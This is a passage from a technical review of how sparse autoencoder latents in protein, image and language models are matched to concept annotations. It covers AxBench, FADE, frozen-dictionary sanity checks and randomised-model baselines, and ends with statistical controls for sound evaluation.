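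One can also change the autoencoder so that its latents fire on longer stretches. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) added a loss term that encourages each residue to have activations similar to those of at least one close neighbour. They tested 40,960 latents on 270 experimentally verified motifs. They excluded motifs with fewer than 20 annotated residues, because with so many latents, one might match a small motif by chance. The best latent for each motif had a median AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a standard autoencoder.

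However, a high AUC did not always mean that a latent had been matched to the right concept. Latent 27416 matched 17 different motifs with an AUC above 0.9, and all 17 occur at the end of the protein chain. The latent fires in 96% of proteins with a known motif at that end, but also in 39% of randomly chosen proteins. Naming it after any one of the 17 motifs would be a mistake, because a motif's position in the chain is enough to separate it from the rest of the protein, much as the last character of a text was enough to separate ChatGPT's writing from human writing.

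Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, also use annotations during training. They assign certain latents to concepts in advance and tie each one's encoder direction to a classifier trained on the annotations. This can produce more useful latents, but their agreement with the annotations is then partly a result of the design, so it is much weaker evidence of which concepts would have appeared without supervision.

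Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Averaged over 21 layers, the best latents had an F1 of 0.84 for amino-acid types, 0.67 for local structures such as helices, and only 0.21 for Swiss-Prot's functional annotations. A latent for an amino acid can easily be mistaken for one with a more specialised function. If histidine makes up 2% of all residues but 30% of those that bind zinc, a latent that fires on every histidine and nothing else will fire 15 times as often at zinc-binding residues as on average, even though it doesn't represent zinc.

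Jedryszek and Crook therefore compared zinc-binding residues only with other residues of the same types. Four latents were still active 6 to 13 times as often at zinc sites, so the amino acid alone cannot explain the difference. They applied this check to the descriptions of 17 latents that had passed an earlier test of coherence. The amino acid named in the description was correct for all 17, and the biological context was correct for 11 of the 16 where they could test it. A comparison by domain alone would not have separated these two parts of the description.

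### Several latents for one attribute of an image

Image annotations can be too broad in a different way. "Striped belly" may correspond to one latent for stripes and another for bellies, or to separate latents for several kinds of striped bird. No single latent then has a high F1, even if a few of them together identify the attribute. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match each attribute to a small group of latents.

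The photographs came from two collections, CUB and COCO. CUB contains birds, annotated for 312 attributes such as the colour of the upper parts and the shape of the bill. COCO contains everyday scenes, annotated for 80 kinds of object. Autoencoders of four designs, with 128 to 4,096 latents, were trained on the activations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. Each image has one activation vector, so the test covers whether an attribute is present, not where it is in the image.

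Their procedure adds one latent at a time. It first selects the latent that best matches the annotations, then removes the positive images on which that latent fires, and selects the next latent by how well it matches the positives that remain. The group counts as firing when any of its latents fires. The procedure stops at a set maximum, usually three, or when another latent no longer improves the group's F1. (One formula in the paper requires all the latents to fire, but the algorithm itself uses the any-latent rule.)

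The selection step favours precision over recall by using the score

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{0.25\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}} .$$

A small example shows why. Ten images have a striped belly, and three latents respond to some of them:

| Latent | Striped bellies | Other images | F1 | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
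| C | 5, including the 4 that B misses | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

One-to-one matching picks latent A, with an F1 of 0.82. Selection by $F_{0.5}$ picks B and then C, which together find all ten images with no false positives, for an F1 of 1. If the procedure used F1 to select latents, it would start with A and could never remove A's three false positives. Adding C would find the last striped belly but raise the F1 to only 0.87.

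This is stricter than the method Bondielli and colleagues used for parts of speech, which added latents until they covered 95% of a class, regardless of false positives. Klotz and colleagues compared their procedure with taking the latents that have the highest individual F1. They measured average F1 minus the score of an untrained autoencoder, which corrects for wider autoencoders having more latents to choose from. With ten latents per attribute, Matryoshka autoencoders of width 256 on COCO scored 0.34 with the new procedure and 0.08 with the simpler one. At width 2,048, they scored 0.40 and 0.16.

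Groups of up to three latents also scored higher than single latents for all four designs, on both collections and with both image models. Klotz and colleagues show this gain mainly in graphs. In one example, with 256 latents, the four images that most activated the single latent for "horse" showed three horses and a dog, while the four that most activated the group all showed horses. The groups still scored well below linear probes for the bird attributes. When groups could contain up to 20 latents, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer, and a few needed more than ten. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder has not properly learned an attribute that needs so many.

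Grouping could not fix some mismatches. For "orange upper parts", three of the four images that activated the latents most strongly showed birds that were orange underneath, so the latents had captured the colour but not its position on the body. For "striped breast", one of the most strongly activating images clearly showed stripes that the annotation had missed. The latent for "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball.

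### Changing one attribute of the image

The tennis latent could score well on ordinary photographs because tennis and balls usually occur together. To separate them, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. The image generator Flux2 removed an object from a COCO scene or changed one feature of a bird, such as a solid belly to a striped one, and left the rest unchanged. A latent that responds to tennis should stay active after the ball is removed.

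For each pair, the researchers recorded whether the group matched to an attribute switched on (+1), switched off (−1) or did not change (0). They averaged this over all pairs, separately for the attribute added and the one removed, and computed

$$\text{score}=\Delta_{\text{added}}-\Delta_{\text{removed}} .$$

Suppose the group for "striped" switches on in 60% of edits and off in 5%, and the group for "solid" switches off in 40% and on in 10%. The averages are 0.55 and −0.30, so the score is 0.85. For COCO, where the edits only remove objects, the first term is zero. A group that fires on nearly everything adds almost nothing to the score, because it is on both before and after the edit.

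The final sets contain 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The researchers checked every scene by hand and rejected 36% of the edits that an automatic check had accepted. For birds, they inspected only the pairs that the automatic check had flagged. When they checked a sample of the unflagged bird pairs without knowing which were which, they rejected about 11%, so a similar share of the bird edits may be faulty.

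Higher matching scores did not always mean a better response to edits. With TopK autoencoders on CLIP's bird images, matching improved up to a width of 2,048, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply, perhaps because species share attributes. A wide autoencoder may have latents for individual species, and the latents for three striped species can together reproduce much of the annotation "striped". An edit that changes the belly but preserves the species would leave these latents active.

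Across all the autoencoders, matching and response to edits were positively correlated for birds. For scenes, the correlation was near zero for groups and negative for single latents. Klotz and colleagues recommend autoencoders of moderate width as a compromise. However, the decline at larger widths was much milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka autoencoders on birds kept improving with width.

The researchers also checked attributes that an edit should not have changed. On average, the matched groups changed state for 12% of these in scenes and 21% in birds. They consider these rates low, but 21% is substantial for attributes that were supposed to stay the same. Some of the changes may come from imperfect edits, and some from latents that respond to more than their attribute.

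Mutations allow a comparable test for proteins, because experiments have measured how single changes to a protein affect its function. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* first matched latents to annotations such as "kinase domain", then examined how mutations changed their activations. Proteins lost more function when a mutation pushed a matched latent below its normal activation at more positions. The study did not train its latents on the measurements of function, so this result is evidence that the matched latents respond to something biologically important, though not that each annotation describes its latent exactly.

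### Which remedy suits which mismatch

Counting recall by domain still tests a single latent but doesn't require it to cover the whole annotation. This suits an annotation that extends over many positions when the latent marks a few of them. If an annotation combines several kinds of case, it can be matched to a group of latents that together must cover all the positive cases.

Neither would work well in place of the other. Latent 7653 fires on two residues of a tyrosine recombinase domain. Covering the whole domain with latents like it would take about 90 of them, and nobody could describe that group simply. Conversely, an attribute that applies to a whole image has no smaller parts over which to relax recall.

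Each remedy can also overstate agreement. Recall by domain gives full credit for one correct residue, so a latent for a common feature inside a domain can score as well as a latent for the domain itself. Group matching can match an attribute to a set of latents that each represent something else, such as three species of bird. This risk grows with the size of the group and the number of latents available. The algorithm also selects a group using the same annotations that are then used to score it. Testing the chosen group on separate images, as Simon and Zou did with proteins, would give a fairer estimate.

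The edited images help with the second problem, since a group of species latents will not respond to a new belly pattern. The simplest precaution against the first is to report recall both by residue and by domain. Latent 7653 has a recall of 0.011 by residue and 1.0 by domain, so it activates in every domain but on only about 1% of the residues.

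## Annotations written by a language model from the latent's own description

People had annotated stripes and tennis balls before anyone edited the images, but no annotated dataset exists for most latents' descriptions. For instance, one latent that Google DeepMind released for Gemma is described as "references to debugging processes and tools". A generative model can produce examples from the description instead. For image models, *CoSy* (2024) generated pictures from a unit's description and used AUC to compare the unit's activations on those pictures with its activations on ordinary ones.

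Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, did the same with text and also trained supervised detectors on the generated texts. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma 2 9B (layers 20 and 31). For each of these layers, they sampled 500 descriptions of Gemma Scope latents from Neuronpedia, a public website. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini had written most of the descriptions.

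### How AxBench makes its texts

The dataset contains three kinds of text.

- **Positives.** GPT-4o mini answers an ordinary instruction, such as a question about private schools, and works the concept into its answer. The prompt asks it to avoid copying words from the description and allows the result to be somewhat incoherent.
- **Negatives.** Gemma answers other instructions without any mention of the concept. The same negatives serve all the concepts, which saves money.
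- **Hard negatives.** GPT-4o mini lists words related to the concept, finds those with a second, unrelated meaning, and writes texts that use them in that meaning. For "terms related to root in mathematical contexts", a hard negative could mention the root of a tree. Only the test set includes these.

Each concept has 72 positive and 72 negative training texts and about 72 test texts, half of them positive. The annotations record what GPT-4o mini was prompted to write, so a text counts as positive even if the model handled the concept badly.

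Wu and colleagues compared the latent that the description came from with several alternatives. One was a reselected latent, chosen from the same autoencoder for having the highest AUC on the 144 training texts. Another was a difference-in-means detector, which subtracts the average activation vector of the negatives from that of the positives and scores each token by its dot product with the result. They also trained a linear probe and a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, not Gemma's activations. Finally, they gave a language model the description and had it rate each text from 0 to 2.

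| Mean AUC | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original latent | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |
| Reselected latent | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Difference in means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
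| Language model's rating | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |

The difference between the linear probe and difference in means was not statistically significant. Adding 3,600 negatives per concept, so that only about 1% of texts were positive, hardly changed how the methods ranked by F1. In the other half of the benchmark, which tests whether a method can make the model write about a concept, latents did far worse than prompting the model.

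An average AUC of 0.695 does not show how many individual descriptions are wrong. All 500 latents might be mediocre detectors, or 39% might be perfect and the rest no better than chance, since $0.39\times 1+0.61\times 0.5\approx 0.695$.

*Position* (2025), which recommends autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, points out that AxBench tests concepts known in advance. It argues that latents are at a disadvantage there because they contain less information than the activations they reconstruct. This could explain why the reselected latent does slightly worse than the probe, but not the much larger shortfall of the original latent, which should have an advantage on a concept taken from its own description.

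### How much reselection explains

The original latent could score badly because it is a poor latent, because its description is wrong, or because the generated texts differ from the natural texts on which it fires. Reselection helps to separate these causes because the replacement latent comes from the same autoencoder and is scored on the same test. On average, reselection removes 0.222 of the 0.245 gap between the original latent and the linear probe, or about 90%.

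Wu and colleagues attribute the latents' poor performance "at least partially" to the limits of automated descriptions, which often name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Nine tenths is best read as an upper limit on the descriptions' share, because reselection can also make up for other faults. If a latent has the right description but fires on only a third of the relevant cases, as can happen with absorption, reselection will replace it with a latent that has better recall.

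Reselection can also pick a latent that suits the generated texts without matching the description. In the training set, GPT-4o mini wrote every positive and Gemma wrote every negative, so a latent that responds to GPT-4o mini's style would separate them perfectly. The hard negatives offer some protection because GPT-4o mini wrote them too. If they make up a share $h$ of the test negatives, a pure style detector has an AUC of

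$$1-\frac{h}{2},$$

which is 0.75 when half of the negatives are hard. Style alone is therefore unlikely to explain an average of 0.917 unless hard negatives are rare. But word counts reach 0.914 without any access to the model, and Wu and colleagues say that this baseline exploits statistical biases in the generated text.

A later experiment gives another reason for caution about the reselected latents. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) replaced the autoencoder with a clustering method that divides the activation space into regions. She scored each text by how close its tokens came to a region's average direction and chose one region per concept by the rule used to reselect latents. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the best version, with 5,796 regions, reached an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.911 for the reselected latents.

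A much coarser version with 226 regions still reached 0.889, even though many of the 500 concepts had to share a region. A detector can evidently score close to 0.9 on this test without being specific to the concept, so such a score is not enough to show that the description fits a reselected latent.

Some of the remaining gap to the probe probably comes from the latents themselves. In the synthetic data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where errors in descriptions or generated text could not explain a gap, the best latents still did worse than probes.

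### New descriptions for the same latents

A more direct way to measure the effect of descriptions is to rewrite them and keep the latents. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, did this for 1,000 randomly chosen latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model strongly activating passages and a prompt they had improved by examining earlier descriptions. They then tested the old and new descriptions in two ways:

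- **Generated texts.** A language model writes texts from the description, and the researchers compare the latent's activations on them with its activations on random natural texts. They call this measure clarity.
- **Natural texts.** The researchers sample natural texts across a range of activations, including the strongest. A language model rates how clearly each contains the concept, and they leave out the partial cases. They call this measure responsiveness.

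Both measures convert AUC to a score of $|2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1|$, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Width | Source of description | Generated texts | Natural texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 16,000 | Rewritten | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 65,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 65,000 | Rewritten | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The rewritten descriptions did better in every comparison, which is good evidence that many of the Neuronpedia descriptions were at fault. On generated texts at the smaller width, the improvement corresponds to a rise in AUC from about 0.72 to 0.79, if few latents score below chance. In AxBench, reselection at the same layer raised AUC by 0.156, about twice as much. The two tests use different negatives, and better descriptions might close more of the gap, but the comparison supports treating the gain from reselection as an upper limit. The rewriting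 may work less well elsewhere, because Puri and colleagues developed their prompt on this layer.

Scores fell as the autoencoder got wider. Puri and colleagues suggest that wider autoencoders divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words. This may partly explain why AxBench's original latents did worse on the 9B model, whose autoencoders had 131,000 latents instead of 16,000.

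In some cases, latents score lower on generated texts because their descriptions are too broad. One latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "she has three wins under her belt", but its description is just "belt". A language model asked to write about belts will mostly produce texts about clothing, which don't activate the latent. The description does well on natural texts because the passages that activate the latent all contain the word. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of latents with this pattern. AxBench would give such a latent a low score, and a reader might conclude that it detects nothing coherent, when the description only needs a few more words.

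### The 2026 rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated latents because it used poor descriptions. They took their descriptions from people instead of a language model. Users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and Jørgensen and Hansen used these tags as annotations for posts from 11 sites. They counted a latent as detecting a tag if it fired on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, and they chose that share separately for each latent and tag.

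They matched latents to tags by a calibrated F1, which estimates what F1 would be if a fixed share $\pi_0$ of posts had the tag:

$$F_1^{c}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TPR}}{2\,\mathrm{TPR}+\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{FNR}} .$$

TPR is recall, FNR is the share of positive posts the latent misses, and FPR is the share of negative posts on which it fires. Calibrated F1 assumes the same share of positives, $\pi_0$, for every tag, which makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which penalises false positives heavily. A latent with a recall of 0.675 and a false-positive rate of 0.31% has an F1 of 0.77 when 4% of cases are positive, but a calibrated F1 of 0.28.

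They chose this value by trial and error, checking how well the matched tags described what the latents made the model write. They hypothesise that a low value works because users often leave out tags for secondary topics. A post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without having a "Europe" tag. The heavy penalty favours a high cut-off, so a latent has to fire on much of the post, and a topic that prominent is more likely to have a tag.

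After matching, they kept only tags with at least 50 posts and latents whose score on a separate measure predicted an effect on the model's output, then took the 50 best pairs. They raised the activation of each chosen latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, at layers 17 and 32, and scored the resulting text with AxBench's steering test. Overall, the latents scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, but below prompting.

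The concept rating is the only part of the steering score that depends on the description. With Neuronpedia descriptions, latents scored far below prompting on this rating. Using tags instead closed most of the gap, which suggests that a tag often names what the latent makes the model write about.

However, the comparison also used different latents for each method. The Neuronpedia baseline used 100 random latents, while the new method used its best matches. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore tested their selected latents with the original Neuronpedia descriptions. These still steered better than random latents, so part of the improvement came from selecting better latents. The third result is that leaving out the score for predicted effects on the output made little difference, so matching a latent to annotated posts was mostly enough to find a description that also fitted its effect.

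The rebuttal does not repeat the concept-detection test, so the AUC of 0.695 for the original latents is unchanged. The method also steered Llama 3.1 8B poorly, and the language model that judged the output made clear mistakes. For example, when a latent matched to the tag "training" caused Gemma to fill a drawing with the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), the judge scored the text 0 for containing the concept.

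### Concepts that the description omits

AxBench's generated texts have a more basic limitation, because the description being tested also determines the test data. Suppose a latent fires on every text about baseball and every text about tax law, but its description is just "baseball". GPT-4o mini writes positives about baseball, and Gemma's answers to general instructions will rarely mention tax law. The hard negatives would not expose the problem either, because they use words related to baseball in other senses, such as "bat" for the animal. The latent could therefore reach an AUC of 1. But if tax law were twice as common as baseball in ordinary text, two thirds of the latent's firings there would be on tax law, which the description omits.

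The same problem affects descriptions that are too narrow, such as "dogs" for a latent that fires on all animals, because few of the negatives will contain other animals. A description that is too broad is easier to detect, since the generated texts should include cases where the latent does not fire. Generated texts therefore test recall much better than precision. Even a measure that passed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests cannot count false positives on a topic that never occurs in the data.

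The linear probe is trained on texts generated from the same description, so a high score does not remove the circularity. The score shows that Gemma's activations separate those texts, but it does not test whether the description fits the latent.

Checking a description against natural texts on which the unit fires can reveal what the description omits. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested descriptions of 300 neurons in two ways. The researchers checked whether each neuron fired on sentences containing text that fitted its description. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the description covered it. In the baseball example, the text found by this search would include passages about tax law.

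Puri and colleagues similarly use a measure called purity, which falls when texts without the described concept also activate a unit strongly. They used it to show that one unit responds to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words. On a scale where 1 is perfect, purity for the 16,000-latent autoencoder averaged 0.60 with Neuronpedia descriptions and 0.69 with rewritten ones.

These checks still depend on a language model to decide whether each natural text fits the description. In a comparison by Puri and colleagues, GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o judged not to contain the concept. There were 243,233 such texts, so the two models disagreed on about 16,000 of them, compared with 19,716 texts that GPT-4o judged to contain the concept clearly. Some of the disagreements were probably over partial cases, which the measures leave out. For a rare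 concept, though, even a small error rate can produce enough wrong annotations to distort a latent's measured precision.

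## Matches that untrained dictionaries also produce

Reselecting a latent for an AxBench concept means searching a whole autoencoder for the best match. A search over 16,384 latents finds a fairly good match for almost any concept, even one that no latent represents. Part of that match is due to chance in the particular examples and disappears on new ones. Another part persists on new examples, because when the model already separates two groups of texts, even a random direction reflects some of the differences between them. To see how good these matches get, researchers have tested dictionaries (an autoencoder's full set of latents) with some parts left random.

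### How good the luckiest latent looks

Suppose a latent's activations have nothing to do with the concept. On a sample of $m$ positive and $n$ negative examples, its AUC averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,m\,n}} .$$

With 50 examples of each, the standard deviation is 0.058. The highest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about four standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16,384 meaningless latents scores about $0.5+4\times 0.058\approx 0.73$.

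| Examples of each class | Standard deviation of one AUC | Best of 16,384 latents | Best of a million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The number of examples matters much more than the width of the autoencoder. The calculation assumes that the latents are independent and that their scores are continuous, with no ties. Real latents overlap, so they behave like a smaller number of independent ones, but the best score falls only slowly as that number shrinks. If the 16,384 latents behaved like only 1,000 independent ones, the best latent would still reach 0.69.

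Sparse firing changes the result much more, because a latent that is zero on nearly every example produces mostly ties, which keep its AUC close to 0.5. If each latent fires on a random 1% of texts, the standard deviation of the AUC with 50 examples of each class falls to about 0.010. The best latent then typically fires on five positives and no negatives, which gives an AUC of 0.55.

That latent also has a precision of 1. Almost 900 of the 16,384 meaningless latents would fire at least twice and only on positives. Perfect precision over a handful of firings is therefore very weak evidence for a description, even when the AUC is not misleadingly high.

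Testing on held-out data removes this kind of luck, because a meaningless latent has an expected AUC of 0.5 on new examples, however well it did in the search. AxBench's reselected latents averaged an AUC of 0.917 on separate test texts, whereas luck could produce a best AUC of about 0.7 on the 72 training texts of each class.

### What a random direction can detect

Now suppose the activation vectors of the positive and negative texts form two round clouds with the same spread, and that their centres are $D$ standard deviations apart. A direction whose cosine with the line between the centres is $c$ separates the two classes with an AUC of

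$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,D}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $D=3$, the line itself ($c=1$) gives an AUC of 0.98. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.08 with that line and an AUC of 0.57. This is the direction's true AUC, so it stays at 0.57 on any amount of held-out data.

The best random direction's score depends heavily on the number of dimensions. If the activations varied in only 100 dimensions, the best random direction would have a cosine of about 0.38 and an AUC of 0.79. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

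### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary autoencoders alongside three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the autoencoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
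- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions keep their random starting values, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents per autoencoder and the same training text for every version. The researchers measured sparse probing with SAEBench's tasks, which include identifying a person's profession, the language of a text and the topic of a news article.

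The causal editing test used a benchmark called RAVEL. Given a statement such as "Paris is in France", it replaces some latents' activations at "Paris" with their activations at "Tokyo". A trained mask selects which latents to replace. A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score is the average of how often edits change the intended attribute and how often they preserve the others.

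The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Probing accuracy, one latent | Probing accuracy, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained autoencoders on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which is far behind trained autoencoders on editing. The editing score of 0.73 comes from a different baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, which is 0.06 behind on probing.

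Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures cannot show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They attribute the probing scores to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept by chance. They say their results are a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

### How much the frozen dictionaries still learn

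The strongest evidence against this conclusion is in the paper's own detailed results, which compare the fully trained autoencoder with five frozen variants across two autoencoder designs and three model layers. The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is poor evidence that two versions are equally good.

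Sparse probing uses only the latents' activations, which the encoder computes. In both versions with a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns freely, so their probing scores don't measure how well random detectors perform. The version with a frozen encoder does test this, and it had the lowest single-latent accuracy of the three versions in the table.

The frozen encoder still beat chance, which is 0.50 on these tasks, by 0.138. That is 62% of the trained autoencoder's 0.221 lead over chance. Across both designs and all three layers, the share ranged from 61% to 80%. The best of many random directions therefore achieves well over half of a single trained latent's lead over chance on these tasks.

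Each direction in the soft-frozen decoder must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept's direction has a negligible chance of falling within the permitted range of any latent. But a latent can partly align with a concept outside that range. It can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept's direction perpendicular to its starting value, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. The main latent for S had a cosine of about 0.6 with its probe. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, but even this limit permits a cosine of 0.31 with a concept, about 15 times the typical value for a random direction.

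Some of the editing scores are of little use for judging any version, because an edit that changed nothing would preserve every other attribute and score about 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, all versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance in the activations and had a probing accuracy of 0.500, yet its editing score was 0.485, close to those of the other frozen versions. Only the layer 12 scores, which are well above 0.5, provide real evidence that partly random dictionaries can support edits.

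Another possible reply is that latents represent concepts in groups, so testing one at a time misses what training achieves. Korznikov and colleagues answer that when they used five latents together, the best frozen version was still only 3.0% to 7.9% behind the fully trained one, although in all six comparisons that frozen version had a trained encoder. They also point out that if only groups were meaningful, there would be little justification for the common practice of describing latents individually.

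The frozen encoder's latents were much harder to describe. GPT-4o mini described 200 latents from each version and then predicted from each description which passages activate the latent. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 70%. A random direction can therefore correlate with a concept well enough to help a probe even when it is hard to describe.

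The claim that frozen dictionaries match trained ones is too strong, but a latent's accuracy does need to be compared with an untrained baseline. For example, a single-latent accuracy of 0.72 is only 0.08 higher than the 0.64 that random encoder directions reach.

### Random latents from a trained dictionary

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained classifiers on 20 latents to identify sentiment, news topics and emotions in four datasets. They chose the latents whose firing was most informative about the label, repeated this choice within each training fold, and tested the classifiers on held-out texts. As a simpler baseline, they used 20 active latents drawn at random from the same dictionary.

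Across eight language models, the selected latents averaged 74% to 81% accuracy, and the random ones averaged 46% to 49%. Guessing among the possible answers would average about 35%, so even random latents carry some information about the text.

This gap of about 31 points is much larger than the one between trained and frozen dictionaries, but it reflects the effect of selecting latents, not of training the dictionary. Delisle and Tan's random latents come from a trained autoencoder and were not chosen by searching for good ones. A search through an untrained dictionary would also find latents far better than its average.

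Random directions can also be a misleading baseline. In the middle layers of many models, a few extremely large activations make a single direction account for most of the variance. In Pythia-1.4B, this direction explained 20.5% of the variance in the logarithm of a token's position in the text. Delisle and Tan compared it with 32 random directions, whose 95th percentile was 20.7%, which seems to make the result worthless.

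The dominant direction explains about 96% of the variance in this model. Almost any random direction overlaps with it slightly, and that overlap accounts for most of the variation along the random direction. When the researchers restricted the baseline to directions perpendicular to the dominant one, its 95th percentile fell to 5.0%. The first baseline had been measuring largely the same thing as the direction under test.

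Delisle and Tan also tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five latents. On Gemma 2 2B, five latents chosen from the 50 with the largest effect on the model's predictions worked in about 65% of cases. Five chosen in the same way from random sets of 50 never worked. This test separated the high-effect latents from random ones far more clearly than RAVEL did, perhaps because RAVEL's mask can draw on the whole dictionary. But on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the 50 latents with the largest effects also failed every time, so choosing latents by effect did not always beat choosing them at random.

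### Autoencoders trained on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained the autoencoders normally and randomised the language model instead. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix, so the model had learned nothing from text.

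For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 latents. It then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a passage activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the AUCs for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The difference was clearer in smaller models, which agrees with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues for one-layer models.

The random models' scores seem to come from their token embeddings. A random model starts from the same embedding for "short" wherever the word occurs, so an autoencoder can give that word a latent. In a further control, Heap and colleagues took the trained model and replaced each token's embedding with new noise every time the token occurred, so an autoencoder could no longer do this. Scores fell to about chance.

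To check this, the researchers measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t .$$

A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in trained models. It tended to be lower in randomised models and did not rise in this way, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

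"Fires on the word 'short'" can be a correct description of a latent from a random model, so a correct description doesn't show that the model has learned anything. Annotated concepts are a stricter test because nobody can adjust the concept to fit the latent. Autoencoders trained on random chess models and on shuffled protein models did much worse on annotated concepts than autoencoders trained on the real models.

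Concepts that depend on only a few tokens, such as coordinating conjunctions, are the most likely to be matched by latents even when the model hasn't learned them. An autoencoder trained on a model with random weights could probably cover them about as well as the four latents in the treebank study did.

### Controls for a sound check

Any choice that uses the annotations, including the latent, the sign of its weight, the firing threshold and the size of any group, should be made on one part of the data and scored on another. Held-out scoring keeps the search over latents from inflating the score for a single concept, but testing many concepts still produces chance matches. If a researcher tests 500 concepts at the 5% significance level, about 25 will pass even if none has a matching latent.

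When there are too few examples to split, the score needs a correction for the number of latents searched. With 16,384 latents, dividing a 5% significance level by that number gives a threshold of about 4.5 standard deviations above chance, or an AUC of 0.76 with 50 examples of each class. A more accurate method is to repeat the whole search many times with shuffled annotations and count how often the best latent scores at least as well as the best one did on the real annotations. This accounts for overlapping latents and sparse firing without assumptions about either.

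Neither step removes the real correlations that random directions pick up, so the researcher also needs an untrained dictionary for comparison. It must have the same width as the trained one, because a wider dictionary gives the search more chances to find a match, and the researcher must search both by the same rule. If the claim is about when a latent fires, the encoder directions must be random, because the encoder can still learn when only the decoder is frozen. Korznikov and colleagues also recommend several training runs. Their trained autoencoder's single-latent accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.026 between runs, almost as large as its 0.029 lead over the version with a frozen decoder.

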